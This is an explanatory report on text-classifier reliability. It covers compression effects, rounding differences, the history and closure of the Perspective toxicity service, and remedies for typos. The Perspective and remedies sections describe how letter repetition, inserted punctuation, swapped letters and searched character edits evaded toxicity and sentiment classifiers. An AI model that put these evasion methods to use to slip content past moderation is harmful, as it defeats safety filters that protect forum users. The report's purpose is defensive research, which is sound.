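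The new position numbering saves time because the server no longer has to pad every message to a fixed length, but developers have to train the model with it. Applying it to models trained the old way lowered accuracy by up to 9.9 points and made five of the 15 pretrained GPT-2 models give every text the same label. When models used the new numbering in both training and use, average accuracy stayed within about a third of a point of the original.

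Routines that add numbers in a fixed order keep scores the same across batch sizes, but switching to them changes the scores once. In bf16, the switch changed 2 of 64 labels for the generative classifier, so a company would need to recheck its thresholds afterwards.

Rerunning close calls is the most general remedy for rounding, but also the least certain. The team ran a GPT-2 film-review classifier in bf16 in batches of 32, and reran a text in fp32 if its margin was below a cut-off. They chose the cut-off on 547 texts and tested it on 1,274 others. The two formats gave different labels for 44 of those (3.5%), and the cut-off caught all 44. A similar rule for scores near a threshold of 0.8 reran only 4% of the texts, but missed 3 of the 21 cases in which the action changed. The 547 texts contained fewer disagreements than the team had planned for, so both cut-offs could perform differently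 on new messages.

A company can also avoid most of the rounding problem by running everything in fp32. For language models, this takes twice as much memory and time as bf16, according to Yuan and colleagues. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in bf16 and converts them to fp32 before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full fp32, and in their tests fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between setups. A BERT classifier has about a hundred million parameters instead of several billion, so fp32 needs only about 200 megabytes of extra memory, and many companies could keep using it.

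## What does compressing a model for cheaper hardware do to its reliability?

Phones and low-cost servers have less memory and slower processors than the machines developers train models on. BERT's 110 million parameters take up about 440 megabytes at four bytes each, and every message passes through twelve layers. Companies therefore often compress a classifier before deploying it. They usually check that the smaller version scores about as well as the original on the test set, but a similar score doesn't guarantee that it gives the same answers or handles altered text equally well.

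### How distillation and pruning work

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to copy the probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives the customer's message about two payments probabilities of 0.80 for billing, 0.18 for technical and 0.02 for cancellation. Ordinary training would use only the correct label and push the student's probability for billing towards 1. Distillation minimises a different loss, in which p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's:

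loss = −(p_1 log q_1 + … + p_K log q_K)

A student that outputs 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.94, while one that matches the teacher exactly has the lowest possible loss, 0.57. The student therefore also learns how uncertain the message's label is and which other label is most plausible.

Developers can distil a model already trained on the task, or distil a general-purpose model and then fine-tune the student. DistilBERT is a general-purpose student of BERT with six layers and 66 million parameters. *Beyond Preserved Accuracy* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lists it as twice as fast as BERT.

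Pruning removes parts of a trained network. The simplest kind sets the smallest weights to zero, but this saves no time because ordinary calculation routines still multiply by the zeros. Deleting whole layers does save time, but how much the model's answers change depends heavily on which layers are deleted. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) deleted layers from a 28-layer version of Laya, the open model that scores any list of labels. Deleting the top six layers changed fewer than 1% of its answers, while deleting only the first layer changed 70%.

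The other common method is quantization, which stores the model's numbers in fewer bits.

### Equal accuracy, different answers

Suppose the shop's original classifier and a compressed version each label 90 of 100 messages correctly. The table shows three ways this can happen.

| Both right | Only the original right | Only the compressed version right | Both wrong | Messages with different labels |
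|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 to 10 |
| 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 to 15 |
| 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

The last column has a range because when both versions mislabel a message, they may give the same wrong label or different ones. At least one version is wrong whenever they disagree, so they can disagree on at most 10 + 10 = 20 messages, the sum of their errors.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of disagreement in five chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families. They compared each 16-bit model with up to six quantized versions on seven sets of questions. Accuracy mostly stayed within one point, but the share of answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right reached 13.6% in one case, where accuracy also fell by 2.4 points.

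A more typical case is the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. One 4-bit version lost only 0.15 points of accuracy but changed 10.1% of the answers. About 3.3% went from right to wrong, 3.1% from wrong to right, and 3.7% from one wrong option to another.

The gains and losses nearly cancelled because the model's wrong answers were less stable. The 4-bit version changed 14.6% of the original's wrong answers and 6.0% of its right ones. The original usually had a smaller margin when it was wrong, so a small disturbance was more likely to change its answer, sometimes to the correct one.

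These changes are not inevitable. The most careful 8-bit method changed at most 1.4% of MMLU answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Dutta and colleagues also describe such changes as a warning that may or may not matter in practice. If accuracy holds, the shop's customers are no worse off on average, but an individual customer's messages may stop reaching the right department.

### Recent tests on classifiers

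*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) found less disagreement in a DistilBERT sentiment classifier. Rane converted the classifier with software that prepares models for phones and servers, then compared the converted versions' labels with the original's on 1,938 sentences. The 32-bit conversions changed no labels. The 8-bit versions gave these results.

| Software and 8-bit method | Labels changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
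|---|---|---|
| ExecuTorch, dynamic | 0.26% | +0.05 |
| LiteRT, weights only | 0.67% | +0.05 |
| ONNX Runtime, dynamic | 1.75% | −0.93 |
| LiteRT, static | 2.12% | −0.26 |
| ONNX Runtime, static | 47.16% | −38.49 |

A dynamic method chooses the scale for the network's intermediate values while the network runs, and a static method fixes it in advance from sample texts. One of the two static versions tested was unusable. The other gave different labels for 1.91% of the sentences when it was rebuilt from a different set of 256 sample texts.

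Khan and Tiwari tested several kinds of compression on Laya, using 1,221 questions similar to those it was trained on and 800 from public exam and reasoning tests. The table shows how many answers differed from those of the 32-bit original.

| Compression | Familiar questions | Unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers (bf16) | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| 6-bit weights | 1.3% | 5.9% |
| 4-bit weights | 4.3% | 21.4% |
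| 6 of 28 layers deleted | 0.9% | 9.1% |
| 12 layers deleted | 44% | 62% |
| 12 layers deleted, then distilled | 9% | 45% |

Every compression method changed more answers on the unfamiliar questions, and distillation repaired most of the damage only on the familiar ones. The right-hand column probably overstates the harm, because Laya was close to guessing on those questions before compression. A language model also wrote and labelled the familiar questions, so neither column describes real customers.

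Deleting six layers hardly changed the familiar answers but raised the calibration error from 5.9% to 39.2%. A confidence threshold chosen for the original model would therefore no longer work as intended. A new temperature, fitted without labelled examples, reduced the error to 3.6%.

An ordinary 8-bit conversion for desktop processors changed 30% of Laya's answers. When Khan and Tiwari kept one type of calculation in 32 bits, the figure fell to 2.9%. A badly chosen 8-bit conversion can therefore do far more damage than necessary. A simple accuracy test would have revealed the problem here, because the first conversion had lowered accuracy from 87% to 67%.

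At a stored size of 600 megabytes, the best quantized version changed 1.5% of answers, while the best version with deleted layers changed 11.9%. On six of the tasks, a simple word-counting classifier that needed about 2 megabytes scored 89.9%, compared with 84.2% for Laya, although two of those tasks were new to Laya. A word counter may perform poorly on misspelt words, but a company with cheap hardware could reasonably try one before compressing a large network.

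### Text on which shortcuts fail

In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) tested whether smaller versions of BERT rely more on shortcuts. They used three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, checking claims against evidence, and recognising duplicate questions. For each task, they paired an ordinary test with a harder one on which common shortcuts give wrong answers. For the first task, the harder test was the one on which McCoy and colleagues had found that BERT ignores word order.

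| Model | Sentence pairs, ordinary | Sentence pairs, harder | Claims, ordinary | Claims, harder | Questions, ordinary | Questions, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.2 | 59.8 | 86.2 | 58.9 | 90.9 | 48.9 |
| DistilBERT | 82.3 | 51.2 | 84.5 | 51.9 | 89.9 | 48.1 |
| BERT with 60% of weights pruned | 83.4 | 52.8 | 86.3 | 56.9 | 90.2 | 45.9 |
| Six-layer BERT, not distilled | 81.6 | 52.2 | 85.8 | 54.7 | 90.0 | 46.4 |

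DistilBERT lost 1.9 points on ordinary sentence pairs and 8.6 on harder ones, where guessing gives 50%. When identifying duplicate questions, it lost about one point on each test, so the extra loss on harder inputs does not appear on every task.

Du and colleagues conclude that the compression process contributes significantly to the weakness. Their last comparison only modestly supports this, because a six-layer BERT trained without distillation did nearly as badly as DistilBERT on the harder sentence pairs and claims, and worse on the harder questions. Much of the loss may come from having fewer layers, with or without distillation.

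A model can be compressed without losing accuracy on clean text. *UltraBERT* (2026) describes an encoder pruned from 1.3 billion parameters to 380 million and then distilled. Distillation raised its average score on a standard set of clean-text language tasks from 90.2 to 90.8 in one training set-up and brought no gain in another.

### When compression appears to help

Xu and colleagues compressed BERT in several ways and attacked the compressed models with TextFooler, the program that searches for synonyms that make a classifier fail. The table shows the results on sentence pairs.

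| Version of BERT | Accuracy, clean text | Same label as the original | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.5% | 100% | 8.1% |
| DistilBERT | 82.4% | 88.9% | 5.9% |
| 45% of attention heads removed | 80.9% | 87.8% | 9.1% |
| 8-bit | 80.7% | 89.6% | 40.2% |
| 8-bit, then fine-tuned again | 82.9% | 89.7% | 7.1% |
| 8-bit, then distilled from the original | 84.1% | 94.0% | 7.5% |

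DistilBERT disagreed with the original BERT on 11% of items, though its accuracy was only two points lower. Some of that disagreement might also occur between two full-size BERTs trained with different random seeds, but the experiment did not test this. Distilling the original into the 8-bit version made the two agree more often.

The 8-bit version withstood the attack far better than the original, but after further training it did slightly worse. Using fewer bits therefore can't be the whole explanation. Xu and colleagues suggest that rounding after training stops the model from fitting its training data too closely. Alternatively, rounding errors may hide the small score changes TextFooler uses to choose words. If so, a better search might still find the harmful edits.

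*The Impact of Quantization on the Robustness of Transformer-based Text Classifiers* (Neshaei, Boreshban and colleagues, 2024) also reports a large benefit. On film reviews edited by TextFooler, BERT's accuracy was 6.0% and its 8-bit version's was 27.0%, while their accuracy on clean reviews differed by only 0.6 points. But the team appears to have tested both versions on the same set of edited reviews. TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, so many of its edits barely fool the model it attacks, and a slightly different model may still classify the review correctly. An attacker who could query the 8-bit version would search for edits that fool that version instead.

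Results on random noise are also mixed. *Post-Training Quantization of Generative and Discriminative LSTM Text Classifiers* (2025) covers LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in order. With random character errors, the conventional classifier still performed acceptably at 3 bits. The generative classifier was more robust at full precision but lost that advantage as the number of bits fell.

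von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, compressed Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and tested it on noisy and unfamiliar text. It kept about 97% to 99% of its original robustness score after quantization, 79% to 84% after distillation, and 73% to 92% after pruning. The distilled and pruned versions had lost about half their weights, a much harsher cut than many companies would make.

Two other studies of language models found little or no extra harm from quantization. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), quantization made small models change their answers more often when the options were reordered, but no more than their loss of accuracy would predict. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) tested code-writing models on altered instructions. Quantized models with 1 to 3 billion parameters were often more robust than the originals, while most of those with more than 7 billion were less robust.

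### Which answers change

Quantization mainly changes answers that the original model was unsure about. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), one model answered 16.3% of questions with confidence below 0.7, and those questions accounted for 86% to 100% of the answers that its quantized versions changed. One 4-bit version still changed 11 of the 18,125 answers with confidence of at least 0.9. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that score the quality of other models' answers, with at least 88.9% of the changes occurring at small margins.

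Margins also predicted well which labels changed in Rane's three mildest DistilBERT conversions. They are less useful when a conversion is faulty, because a version that changes half of all labels also changes many with high margins.

Neither Rane nor Khan and Tiwari tested misspelt messages, whose smaller margins probably make such changes more common.

Pruning can also widen the accuracy gap between easy and difficult text. Du and colleagues divided sentence pairs into easy ones, which a classifier could label from the second sentence alone, and difficult ones, which it could not. With 40% of its weights removed, BERT was 16.1 points less accurate on the difficult pairs than on the easy ones, and the gap grew to 22.7 points with 85% removed.

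Compressing a model can reduce its accuracy more for users whose language is less common in the training text. In von Rad and colleagues' tests, a version of Llama 3.1 that was halved in depth and then distilled scored 60.9% on English exam questions, compared with 61.4% for the original. On a multilingual version of the exam, the score fell from 56.0% to 42.8%, a loss that a company testing only in English would have missed.

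### Little of this evidence comes from real devices

Rane ran the phone software on a desktop-type processor and calls this a stand-in for a phone, whose chip may round numbers differently. Khan and Tiwari used a desktop computer, Neshaei and colleagues used a cloud service, and von Rad and colleagues used data-centre GPUs.

Even the speed gains are uncertain. Khan and Tiwari ran Laya on a desktop processor. The 32-bit version took 132 milliseconds per question, the 8-bit version that changed 30% of the answers took 91, and the repaired version took 99. These timings are rough because other programs were running at the same time. The phone tests by Kasa and colleagues did not compare a compressed classifier on a phone with the original on a server.

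## What happened to a widely used classifier in public service?

Researchers trained or fine-tuned most of the classifiers described so far for their own experiments. Perspective, a free service that scores online comments for toxicity, has been open to the public since 2017, and outside teams have tested it repeatedly. Its operator, the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, plans to close it on 31 December 2026.

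A website sends Perspective a comment and receives a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with scores for related qualities such as insult and threat. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. The New York Times and Vox Media used it in their comment systems.

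Jigsaw scaled the score on a set in which half the comments were toxic, so the score is not the probability that a comment on a particular website is toxic. If the score is well calibrated on that set, a comment there that scores 0.80 has 4 to 1 odds of being toxic. On a forum where 5% of comments are toxic, the odds for the same score fall to 4 × 5/95 = 0.21, a probability of about 17%. Each website therefore had to find its own threshold.

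### Nine phrases in 2017

On 24 February 2017, soon after Perspective launched, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues took nine insulting phrases from the samples on its website (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, 2017). They altered the insulting words by repeating a letter, swapping two letters, or inserting punctuation or spaces. They also tested for the opposite kind of error by adding "not", which in most cases turned the insult into a denial. The table gives four of the nine results.

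| Change to the insulting word | Original score | Score after the change | Score with "not" added instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter repeated | 84% | 20% | 73% |
| Punctuation inside the word | 86% | 2% | 74% |
| Two letters swapped | 89% | 17% | 83% |
| Spaces between the letters | 79% | 17% | 68% |

A forum that hid comments scoring 70% or more would have hidden all nine originals and none of the nine altered versions. It would also have hidden seven of the nine phrases with "not", which scored only 6 to 15 points lower than the originals.

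These results prove that such edits existed, but they do not give a failure rate, because the team chose which phrases and words to alter and tried different edits until the score fell. Perspective was "somewhat robust" when the team misspelt toxic words at random, which fits later experiments in which random typos caused fewer errors than deliberate searches. But an edit that worked in one phrase usually worked in others, so someone trying to evade the filter would not have needed a new search for every comment.

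### A model that reads characters

Jigsaw's next model did not use a fixed vocabulary. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues explain in *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) that fixed vocabularies are vulnerable to misspellings, emojis and disguised words. Their model reads bytes, the units in which computers store text (one per English letter). At each position it scores blocks of one to four bytes, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and takes the weighted sum of the blocks' vectors. It then averages neighbouring positions to shorten the sequence. A misspelt word therefore still shares many of its blocks with the correct spelling.

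The developers tested the model on CivilComments, a public collection of online comments. A program replaced letters with symbols or strings that a reader could still recognise, and each letter's chance of being replaced ranged from 0% to 50%. None of the models had trained on such text. All of them ranked comments less accurately as more letters changed, but the new model did best at every level above zero. After further training on comments with 30% of their letters replaced, the new model recovered fully, to an AUROC of 0.860. A conventional multilingual model reached 0.845, about 0.02 below its score on unaltered comments.

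This is good evidence that reading text as bytes helps a classifier handle disguised spellings. But the program picked its replacements at random, so we can't infer much from the test about how a classifier would handle replacements deliberately chosen to fool it. Lees and colleagues caution that the edits do not represent what abusive users do.

Lees and colleagues also report 82.6% accuracy for the worst-served identity group in CivilComments, compared with 70.0% for the best method Koh and colleagues had tried. The two figures are probably not comparable, because Koh and colleagues took the lowest accuracy over every combination of identity and label, while Lees and colleagues describe taking it over identities alone, which mixes the rare toxic comments with the more numerous harmless ones.

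The disguised-spelling test was in English, but when Jigsaw launched the new model in December 2021, it served only ten newly added languages. English and the other languages already on offer kept their older models, though Lees and colleagues planned to move them to the new one later. The launched version was also larger than the one in the spelling test.

### Toxic remarks without toxic words

In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2022) describe a test based on meaning rather than spelling. They wrote 250 short examples, called SASS, in ten categories. Eight categories, such as stereotyping, sarcasm and blackmail, contain remarks that the team considered toxic despite having few or no offensive words. One contains harmless remarks likely to look toxic, often because of a swear word, and one contains neutral remarks.

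Perspective flagged 34 remarks as toxic, but only about 9 of them were among the 181 that the team had labelled toxic. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that were correct with the share of toxic remarks it found, was 0.08. OpenAI's GPT-3, a general-purpose language model from 2020, scored 0.61 when the prompt included a few worked examples.

The test's design guaranteed Perspective a low score. In each of the eight toxic categories, the team kept 15 examples only after checking that Perspective scored them below 0.5, and wrote the other 10 using what it had learned. Perspective could therefore have flagged at most 80 of the 181 toxic examples, or 44%. The team did not filter the examples against GPT-3. On 1,000 random items from an existing hate-speech test, the gap almost disappeared, with F1 scores of 0.48 for Perspective and 0.52 for GPT-3.

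The labels are also open to dispute, because the same three people wrote the examples and labelled them. They expected "You shouldn't think that way" to be rated highly toxic, though many readers would find it harmless without more context. SASS still shows that Perspective could miss hostile remarks that contain no insults. All 18 harmless examples with swear words scored as toxic, which suggests the same reliance on individual words, although the team had looked for such cases.

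Piedras and colleagues assumed they were testing the new character-level model. Jigsaw had not yet moved English to it at launch, and the service gave users no version number, so the researchers had no direct way to check.

### Did Perspective improve after 2017?

*Not-in-Perspective* (Alexiou and Mertoguno, 2026) makes the strongest claim that Perspective failed on slightly altered inputs. Alexiou and Mertoguno took comments from Jigsaw's public datasets and inserted "not" before the most toxic words, which they chose with a profanity filter and Perspective's own scores. This produced sets of 382 and 418 comments. Counting a score below 0.5 as correct, Perspective's accuracy was 0.003 on both sets, or about one comment in each.

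That figure relies on the assumption that "not" makes a comment harmless. No human judges checked this assumption, and it is often false. Alexiou and Mertoguno acknowledge that one of their examples still contained many highly toxic words, because the program had negated only the two that most influenced the score. A high score for such a comment may be correct.

The same assumption makes the proposed remedy look better than it is. The remedy splits a comment into parts, replaces the score x of any toxic negated part with 1 − x, and averages the scores, weighted by length. It was 82% accurate on one set and 87% on the other. But the correct answer was "not toxic" for every comment, so a program that never flagged anything would have scored 100%.

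Their repeat of the 2017 test is more useful, though they print only one of the nine negation results. For that phrase, the score had risen from 84% to 95% without "not" and from 73% to 80% with it. Adding "not" therefore lowered the score by 15 points, compared with 11 in 2017, which is at most a slight improvement. They did not repeat the spelling edits, so their paper can't show whether Perspective got better at handling misspelt insults.

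The paper also does not give the dates of its experiments. It appeared in February 2026, but several of its references have access dates in April 2022. Its results support the narrower claim that Perspective still reacted too weakly to "not" in at least one phrase some years after 2017.

### New scores for unchanged text

All nine original phrases from 2017 scored higher when Alexiou and Mertoguno resubmitted them with small differences in wording. Jigsaw had retrained the model in the meantime. Retraining is reasonable because slang and coded insults change, but it means the same comment can get a different score a few months later.

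In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of about 100,000 sentences that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic text. Its makers had scored the sentences with Perspective by September 2020 and split each one into a prompt and a continuation. The team submitted the same texts to Perspective again in February 2023.

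| | Published scores | New scores |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts scoring above 0.5 | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average score of the prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Whole sentences scoring at least 0.75 | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of toxic prompts fell by 46%. Pozzobon and colleagues report 49%, which does not match their own counts. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

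Many of the new scores were better. The score for a sentence about an Indonesian football club fell from 0.87 to 0.01. The old score was probably high because the club's name includes a word with a sexual meaning in English. Scores for some prompts with unusual compound swear words rose from about 0.1 to above 0.5.

The drop probably overstates how much scores changed on ordinary comments. The dataset contains equal numbers of sentences from each quarter of the scale, chosen by their old scores. Since highly toxic sentences are rare on most websites, the top quarter must have included many that the old model had wrongly scored as toxic, and almost any retrained model would correct some of those. The change is still too large for a website to ignore. A forum that kept a threshold of 0.75 would have flagged only about a fifth as many of these sentences after the update.

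Updates to Perspective distorted research that compared old scores with new ones. HELM, a public benchmark that ranks language models, added models at different times and stored the scores that Perspective gave their output. In April 2023, when HELM was less than six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored output of all 37 models. The share of toxic output changed for only 13 models, but 24 models changed rank. One OpenAI model's share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, which moved it from 35th place to 23rd.

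In another case, the output of a method for making language models less toxic had a published toxicity score of 0.332, but the same output scored 0.236 a few months later. If a rival team had then tested its own method and got 0.28, the new method would have looked better than the old one against the published score, but worse if both outputs had been scored on the same day.

These shifts are harder to trace than the differences between machines. Cankaya says a company should record the exact weights and the GPU model, among other things, to reproduce an answer. Perspective's users could see neither, and they could not choose an older version of the model. Jigsaw had a mailing list for updates but warned that it could not announce every one, and Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that explained the changes they saw. Moving English to the character-level model could have caused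 some of them, but outsiders can't confirm it.

### Research that relied on the scores

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. In 83 of them, researchers tested it or compared other classifiers with it. Another 61 used it to judge language models, 50 to measure toxicity in online discussions, and 29 to filter training text. The remaining 18 were critiques.

Some projects used Perspective in several of these roles at once. Researchers labeled training data with its scores, trained a model on those labels, and then used Perspective again to evaluate the model. Suppose Perspective wrongly scores a harmless phrase as toxic. A model trained on its labels learns to avoid the phrase, and Perspective then gives that model a better score. Independent human labels could reveal the mistake, which more Perspective scores would just repeat.

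The service also scored only the first 501 characters of each text. Jigsaw's published documentation leaves out this limit, which other researchers discovered. A study of long posts could therefore have measured only their openings without its researchers realizing it.

The closure will make some of these problems permanent, because nobody will be able to submit the texts again. Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues scored 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets and published the results. They recorded the time of each request because the service offered no version number. Researchers can use the archive as a fixed reference, but they can't use it to recover the scores earlier versions would have given.

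### The closure, and what it says about other services

In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says that AI capabilities have evolved, demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen, and its mission is moving on to other challenges. It will not help users move to another service. Jigsaw does not cite misspellings, negation or any other robustness failure as a reason, and none of the studies above provides evidence that such failures led to the decision to close the service.

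Other hosted classifiers can change in the same way. OpenAI's free moderation service offers its model under a single name ending in "latest", and Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI may change the model behind that name. Scores could therefore change without notice, but this does not show that they have changed or how large a change would be. A company that downloads an open model can keep the same weights, but some of these models take their definition of harmful text from a prompt, so the company must also keep the prompt unchanged.

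Perspective's record can't be used to estimate how often other services fail. Spelling edits that worked against it in 2017 might fail against a competitor's model or work better. Its faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published model descriptions, training data and its own tests for bias, including bias against some of the groups and dialects discussed earlier. Critics have less to examine when operators publish less, so a shorter list of known faults is not evidence of a better classifier. Hartmann and colleagues cite one comparison on real-world posts in which Perspective detected hate speech very poorly but still did better than the academic models.

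## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

Running a classifier the same way on every server, as described earlier, does not prevent errors caused by typos. To reduce those errors, developers can train on altered text, clean each message before classifying it, change the units that the network reads, or build the classifier so that they can prove certain edits won't change its answer. Training on noisy text takes little extra effort and barely lowers accuracy on clean text, but it prevents only some of the errors. In the experiments below, the methods that offer proof lower accuracy on clean text by about 4 to 21 points and cover a narrow set of edits.

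### Training on noisy text

The simplest remedy is to add random errors to some of the training messages without changing their labels. A network trained on many messages labeled "billing" that contain misspellings such as "paymnets" can learn to treat the pieces of those misspellings as evidence for billing.

In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom fine-tuned Laya on voice-assistant requests, half of them altered with randomly chosen noise such as typos, swapped words or missing accents. This raised accuracy on Portuguese requests with a mixture of errors from 93.0% to 94.6%, averaged over three training runs, compared with 96.4% on clean requests. The training recovered 1.6 of the 3.4 points lost to noise, or about half. In English the gain was 0.8 points.

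Accuracy on clean requests rose by 0.3 points in both languages. This could be chance, and the confidence intervals include a loss of at most 0.2 points. The method also needs no additional labels.

The same program made the noise for training and for testing, so the gain on real typing errors may be smaller. Even the improved accuracy of 94.6% is below the 95% target in Brom's threshold tests, so a threshold that accepts nearly every request would still miss it. Brom reports his typo search only for models trained without noise, so his results don't show how well noisy training protects against a deliberate search.

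### Training on searched edits

Adversarial training trains a classifier on edits found by searching for changes that fool it, instead of on random errors. It made Howe and colleagues' classifiers much more robust, but they did not compare it with training on random errors.

*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn pictures and captions into comparable vectors. The text network can also sort news items by topic without training on labelled news. The team trained a copy of the text network so that its vector for an edited caption stayed close to the original network's vector for the unedited one. To choose each edit, they tried a space at each of 50 random positions, kept the most harmful position, then tried 50 random characters there and kept the most harmful one.

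They then tested the networks with Charmer, the more thorough character search described earlier, allowing one edit per news item. Training on random edits raised accuracy under this attack by 9.9 points, and training on searched edits raised it by 18.7 points. In the main experiment, accuracy under attack rose from 44.5% to 63.3%.

Searching takes time because the program has to repeat it throughout training. Xu names slow searches as the main limit on adversarial training, the most common defence. The table compares more and less thorough searches on a smaller CLIP network.

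| Search used in training | Seconds per 128 texts | Accuracy, clean news | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer, 20 positions | 118.2 | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Charmer, 1 position | 15.2 | 76.4% | 60.2% |
| New search, 50 tries per step | 3.2 | 76.6% | 59.8% |
| New search, 20 tries per step | 1.8 | 76.9% | 58.3% |

A search 37 times as fast gave almost the same protection, but a crude search is not always enough. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* that a slower search still fooled the models that Ebrahimi and colleagues had trained on edits from a fast one.

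Another way to save time is to skip the edited texts. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, a 2025 survey, describes a method that shifts the network's input in whatever direction most raises the loss. The shifted input need not match any spelling a person could type.

The choice of training edits also affects how much of its earlier ability the network loses. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed any one-character edit in training, CLIP's image recognition accuracy fell from 74.7% to 65.5%. The loss was smaller when they banned edits that create a new English word. Without the ban, an edit can turn "cat" into "car", and the network then learns to treat the two captions alike. A shop that trains its classifier on typos could use the same rule to keep "not" from becoming "now".

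Training on one-character edits also helped CLIP resist adversarial searches that made up to five such edits. This result gives no reason to expect protection against synonyms or rewording.

### Correcting the message first

A company can also correct the text before classifying it, without changing the classifier. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) placed a separate network in front of a BERT sentiment classifier and trained it to recognise words with missing, extra or swapped letters, or letters replaced by neighbouring keys. A single character edit, chosen by search to cause an error, lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. The added network raised it to 75%, higher than adversarial training or ready-made spell checkers did.

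Better word recognition did not always make the classifier more robust, because robustness also depended on how much the recogniser's output varied with the misspelling. If each misspelling of "payments" produces a different wrong word, an attacker can choose the most harmful one, but if they all produce the same wrong word, the attacker has only one option.

Simple rules can undo some deliberate disguises. *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, by Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues at Facebook (now Meta), describes two such rules. The first removes a character inserted between all the letters of a word, as in "l.i.k.e". The second looks up symbols that resemble letters and replaces them with those letters. The team tested the rules on classifiers that detect posts begging for likes or comments, after altering every word of more than two letters in the test posts. The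 table gives each classifier's AUROC for ranking begging posts above ordinary ones.

| Classifier | Original posts | Altered posts |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.713 | 0.612 |
| BERT, with the rules | 0.714 | 0.649 |
| FastText | 0.790 | 0.635 |
| FastText, trained partly on altered posts | 0.786 | 0.649 |
| FastText, with the rules | 0.792 | 0.751 |

FastText is an older method that builds word vectors from short strings of letters. The rules recovered about three quarters of the performance it lost on altered posts, without reducing its performance on the original posts. Training on altered posts recovered much less, but this was a weak test of that remedy because the altered posts were used only to train the word vectors.

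The paper's abstract credits the team's new word vectors more than the rules. These vectors place similar spellings close together, and a classifier using them with the rules fell only from 0.704 to 0.673. But the rules are the more useful result, because FastText with the same rules scored higher on both kinds of post, even when its vectors were trained on half as many posts as in the table.

They cover only five of the ten kinds of alteration in the test. They do not repair neighbouring-key typos or swapped letters, so they are better suited to a forum whose users try to evade moderation than to the shop.

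Correcting spelling can also change words that were right. Bhalerao and colleagues count 26 dictionary entries one character away from "like", including "Mike", "Nike", "lime" and "live". A corrector that doesn't know a customer's name may replace it with an ordinary word. A corrector for standard German could also damage dialect, for example by changing "mi" to "mit" ("with") in the Bavarian request "Erinner mi" ("remind me"). The Facebook experiment did not measure either kind of error.

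Accurately converting dialect into something closer to the standard language can also help, as it did with Blaschke and colleagues' Swiss German transcripts. A company should therefore measure accuracy on names and dialect with the corrector on and off. It could also classify both versions of a message and have an employee check it when the labels differ.

A spelling corrector that ignores context doesn't help much when the typo is itself a correctly spelled word, such as "now" for "not" in "I can now log in."

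### Reading bytes or pixels

Another remedy is to do without the tokenizer, which can break a misspelt word into unfamiliar pieces. In a byte-level model, a typo changes one or two bytes and leaves the rest of the word intact. Jigsaw's byte-level model handled disguised spellings better than conventional models did.

Reading text byte by byte makes the input longer. The message "My card shows two payments for one order." has 41 bytes, but only nine tokens if the vocabulary contains all its words. Attention, which compares every position with every other, would then handle 41² = 1,681 pairs instead of 9² = 81, about 21 times as many. Designers reduce this computation by grouping bytes, as Jigsaw did. Reading single characters also doesn't stop a deliberate search for edits that fool the classifier, such as HotFlip.

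Pixel-based models instead draw the text as an image and cut it into small patches. A typo changes the image slightly but hardly affects the number of patches. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned such a model, PIXEL, and several token-based models on 24,000 clean examples per task. The table shows their accuracy on text with typos from MulTypo.

| Task and model | Clean | One typo per ten words | Four typos per ten words |
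|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, BERT | 92.3% | 87.5% | 73.5% |
| Film reviews, RoBERTa | 93.9% | 91.6% | 86.1% |
| Film reviews, PIXEL | 85.5% | 85.1% | 82.6% |
| Sentence pairs, BERT | 76.2% | 69.0% | 58.1% |
| Sentence pairs, RoBERTa | 83.2% | 77.4% | 67.2% |
| Sentence pairs, PIXEL | 62.2% | 61.1% | 57.8% |

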